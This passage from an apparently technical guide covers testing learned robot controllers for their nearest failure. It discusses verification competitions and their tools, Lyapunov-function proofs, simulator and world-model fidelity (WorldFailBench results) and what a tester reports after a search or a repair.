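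Failing to find a proof is not evidence that the controller fails. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for the full box, but CORA could. JuliaReach did succeed for a box a hundred times narrower in each direction. A tester can bisect over the size of the box to find the largest one that can be verified. That size gives a lower bound on the smallest change that causes a failure, and the smallest known failure gives an upper bound.

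A proof also applies only to the model that the tool analysed. Three of the tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and found a starting point from which that version fails.

The controllers in this competition have at most about a thousand neurons and twelve inputs. None of the twelve systems involves grasping, a camera feed or a planner such as RRT. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

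*Neural-network verification* handles much larger networks, but it checks only whether every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output from a single pass through the network. A typical tool bounds the output of each layer in turn and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, with α,β-CROWN first. The largest test network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. Most networks from control problems are far smaller, and one for aircraft collision avoidance has 13,000 parameters. A larger one, with 203,000 parameters, combines an image-based controller for taxiing aircraft with a network that generates the camera image from four numbers, so the tools do not have to consider every possible image.

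For a robot, this kind of proof might show that small errors in sixteen laser readings never change the chosen heading. That does not rule out a collision later in the run. In the cardboard-box test, likewise, the first action changed but no collision followed. To cover a whole run, engineers can look for a *Lyapunov function*, a number computed from the robot's state that falls at every step. If a tool proves that it falls for every state in a suitable region, the robot cannot leave that region. The competition includes such a problem for a quadrotor moving in a plane. To keep the problem manageable, its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small neural network, so a proof applies to that approximation, not to the aircraft itself.

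Rounding errors complicate results close to the failure boundary. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could receive credit for a counterexample when another had proved that none existed. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the allowed set. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues note that the result in borderline cases can still change with the software that runs the network. A robot failure found by bisection can also change with the software, so the tester should record the simulator version and check that a slightly larger deviation also fails.

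### Checking the simulator

Even after the tester has confirmed a failure in simulation and reduced the change that causes it, the failure may still depend on a modelling error. The tester can check this directly by setting up the scenario on the real robot. Suppose the simulated controller begins to fail when a shelf moves 4 centimetres, and people can position the shelf to within 5 millimetres. Trials at 3 and 5 centimetres are then clearly on opposite sides of the predicted boundary. Ten successes out of ten at 3 centimetres would show, with 95% confidence, that the robot succeeds at least 74% of the time at that distance. If the robot fails at 3 centimetres, the simulator has overstated the tolerance, and the tester should try smaller movements until the robot succeeds.

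Replaying only the reported failures cannot reveal scenarios where the simulator wrongly predicts success. A few hardware trials should therefore test scenarios where the controller succeeded in simulation with a small failure margin.

Some developers now replace the simulator with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions. The policy acts on the predicted images, so developers don't have to build a simulated scene. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests, among other things, whether such models reproduce the conditions at which a policy switches from succeeding to failing.

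Zhang and colleagues use two conventional simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, as reference environments. In each, they change the position, orientation or size of one object in steps and run the policy ten times per step. They select 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differ by at least 30 percentage points. With only ten runs per condition, about 26% of pairs would qualify by chance if the true success rate were 50% at both conditions. They therefore fix the list of pairs and remeasure every success rate with new seeds.

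Many of the boundaries are abrupt. In one RoboTwin task, increasing a cup's distance from its original position from 20 to 24 centimetres lowers the success rate from 100% to zero. The table compares the best of seven world models on RoboTwin with a repeat of the simulation. *Order accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the model correctly predicts which condition is worse, and a prediction of no difference counts as wrong. *Gap error* is the average error in the predicted change in success rate, in percentage points. No model is best for all three kinds of change.

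| Change | Order accuracy, best model | Order accuracy, repeat | Gap error, best model | Gap error, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 100% | 46 | 0.5 |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 95% | 49 | 1 |
| Size | 75.8% | 100% | 50 | 2 |

On LIBERO, order accuracy never exceeded 17.5%. In one example, turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees lowered the true success rate from 100% to 70%, but three of the models predicted 0% at both angles.

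Across RoboTwin, 95.2% of the predicted changes were too small. This percentage exaggerates the problem, because a model cannot overpredict a drop from 100% to zero. The gap errors are better evidence, and errors of 46 points or more are far too large for locating a boundary. A nearest-failure search inside one of these models could report that the policy easily tolerates a change that actually makes it fail. Zhang and colleagues also ran a real humanoid robot, but only to compare the types and stages of failure, so the boundary results show agreement with a simulator, not with physical tests.

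### What to report

Others can judge or repeat a nearest-failure result only if they know how the tester obtained it. The last column contains invented entries for a learned policy in the navigation arena.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Nominal scenario, quantities varied, units and how they combine | Euclidean, in centimetres, over fifteen matched obstacle points |
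| Prior | The distribution and its source, or that there was none | None |
| Failure rule | Thresholds, time limit and, for random controllers, the required failure rate | More than 5 cm from the target after 500 steps |
| Seeds | What was fixed, and how many fresh reruns the failure survived | Policy and simulator both deterministic; same result after a restart |
| Rollouts | The total, including shrinking and abandoned searches | 60,000 |
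| Independent runs | The number of starts and where each one ended | Eight of ten ended at 3.1 cm, two at 5.4 cm |
| Solvability | How the tester knows that the task was still possible | A route round the outside is always open |
| Bounds | The nearest failure found, and any region shown to be free of failures | Fails at 3.1 cm, succeeds at 3.0 cm on the same line; no lower bound |

A search with few rollouts tends to stop at a more distant failure than a longer search would find, which makes the controller look more robust. Two controllers can be compared only if their searches used similar numbers of rollouts.

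After a repair, the old distance to the nearest failure no longer applies. Suppose the nearest failure was at 4 centimetres and the next kind of failure was at 5. A repair that moves the first to 9 centimetres raises the tolerance to 5 at most, and it may create a new failure at 3, which would lower the tolerance to 3. Rerunning the old failing scenarios is a quick check that the repair worked, but the tester also needs a complete new search, with at least the original budget and some starting points that don't come from the old failures.
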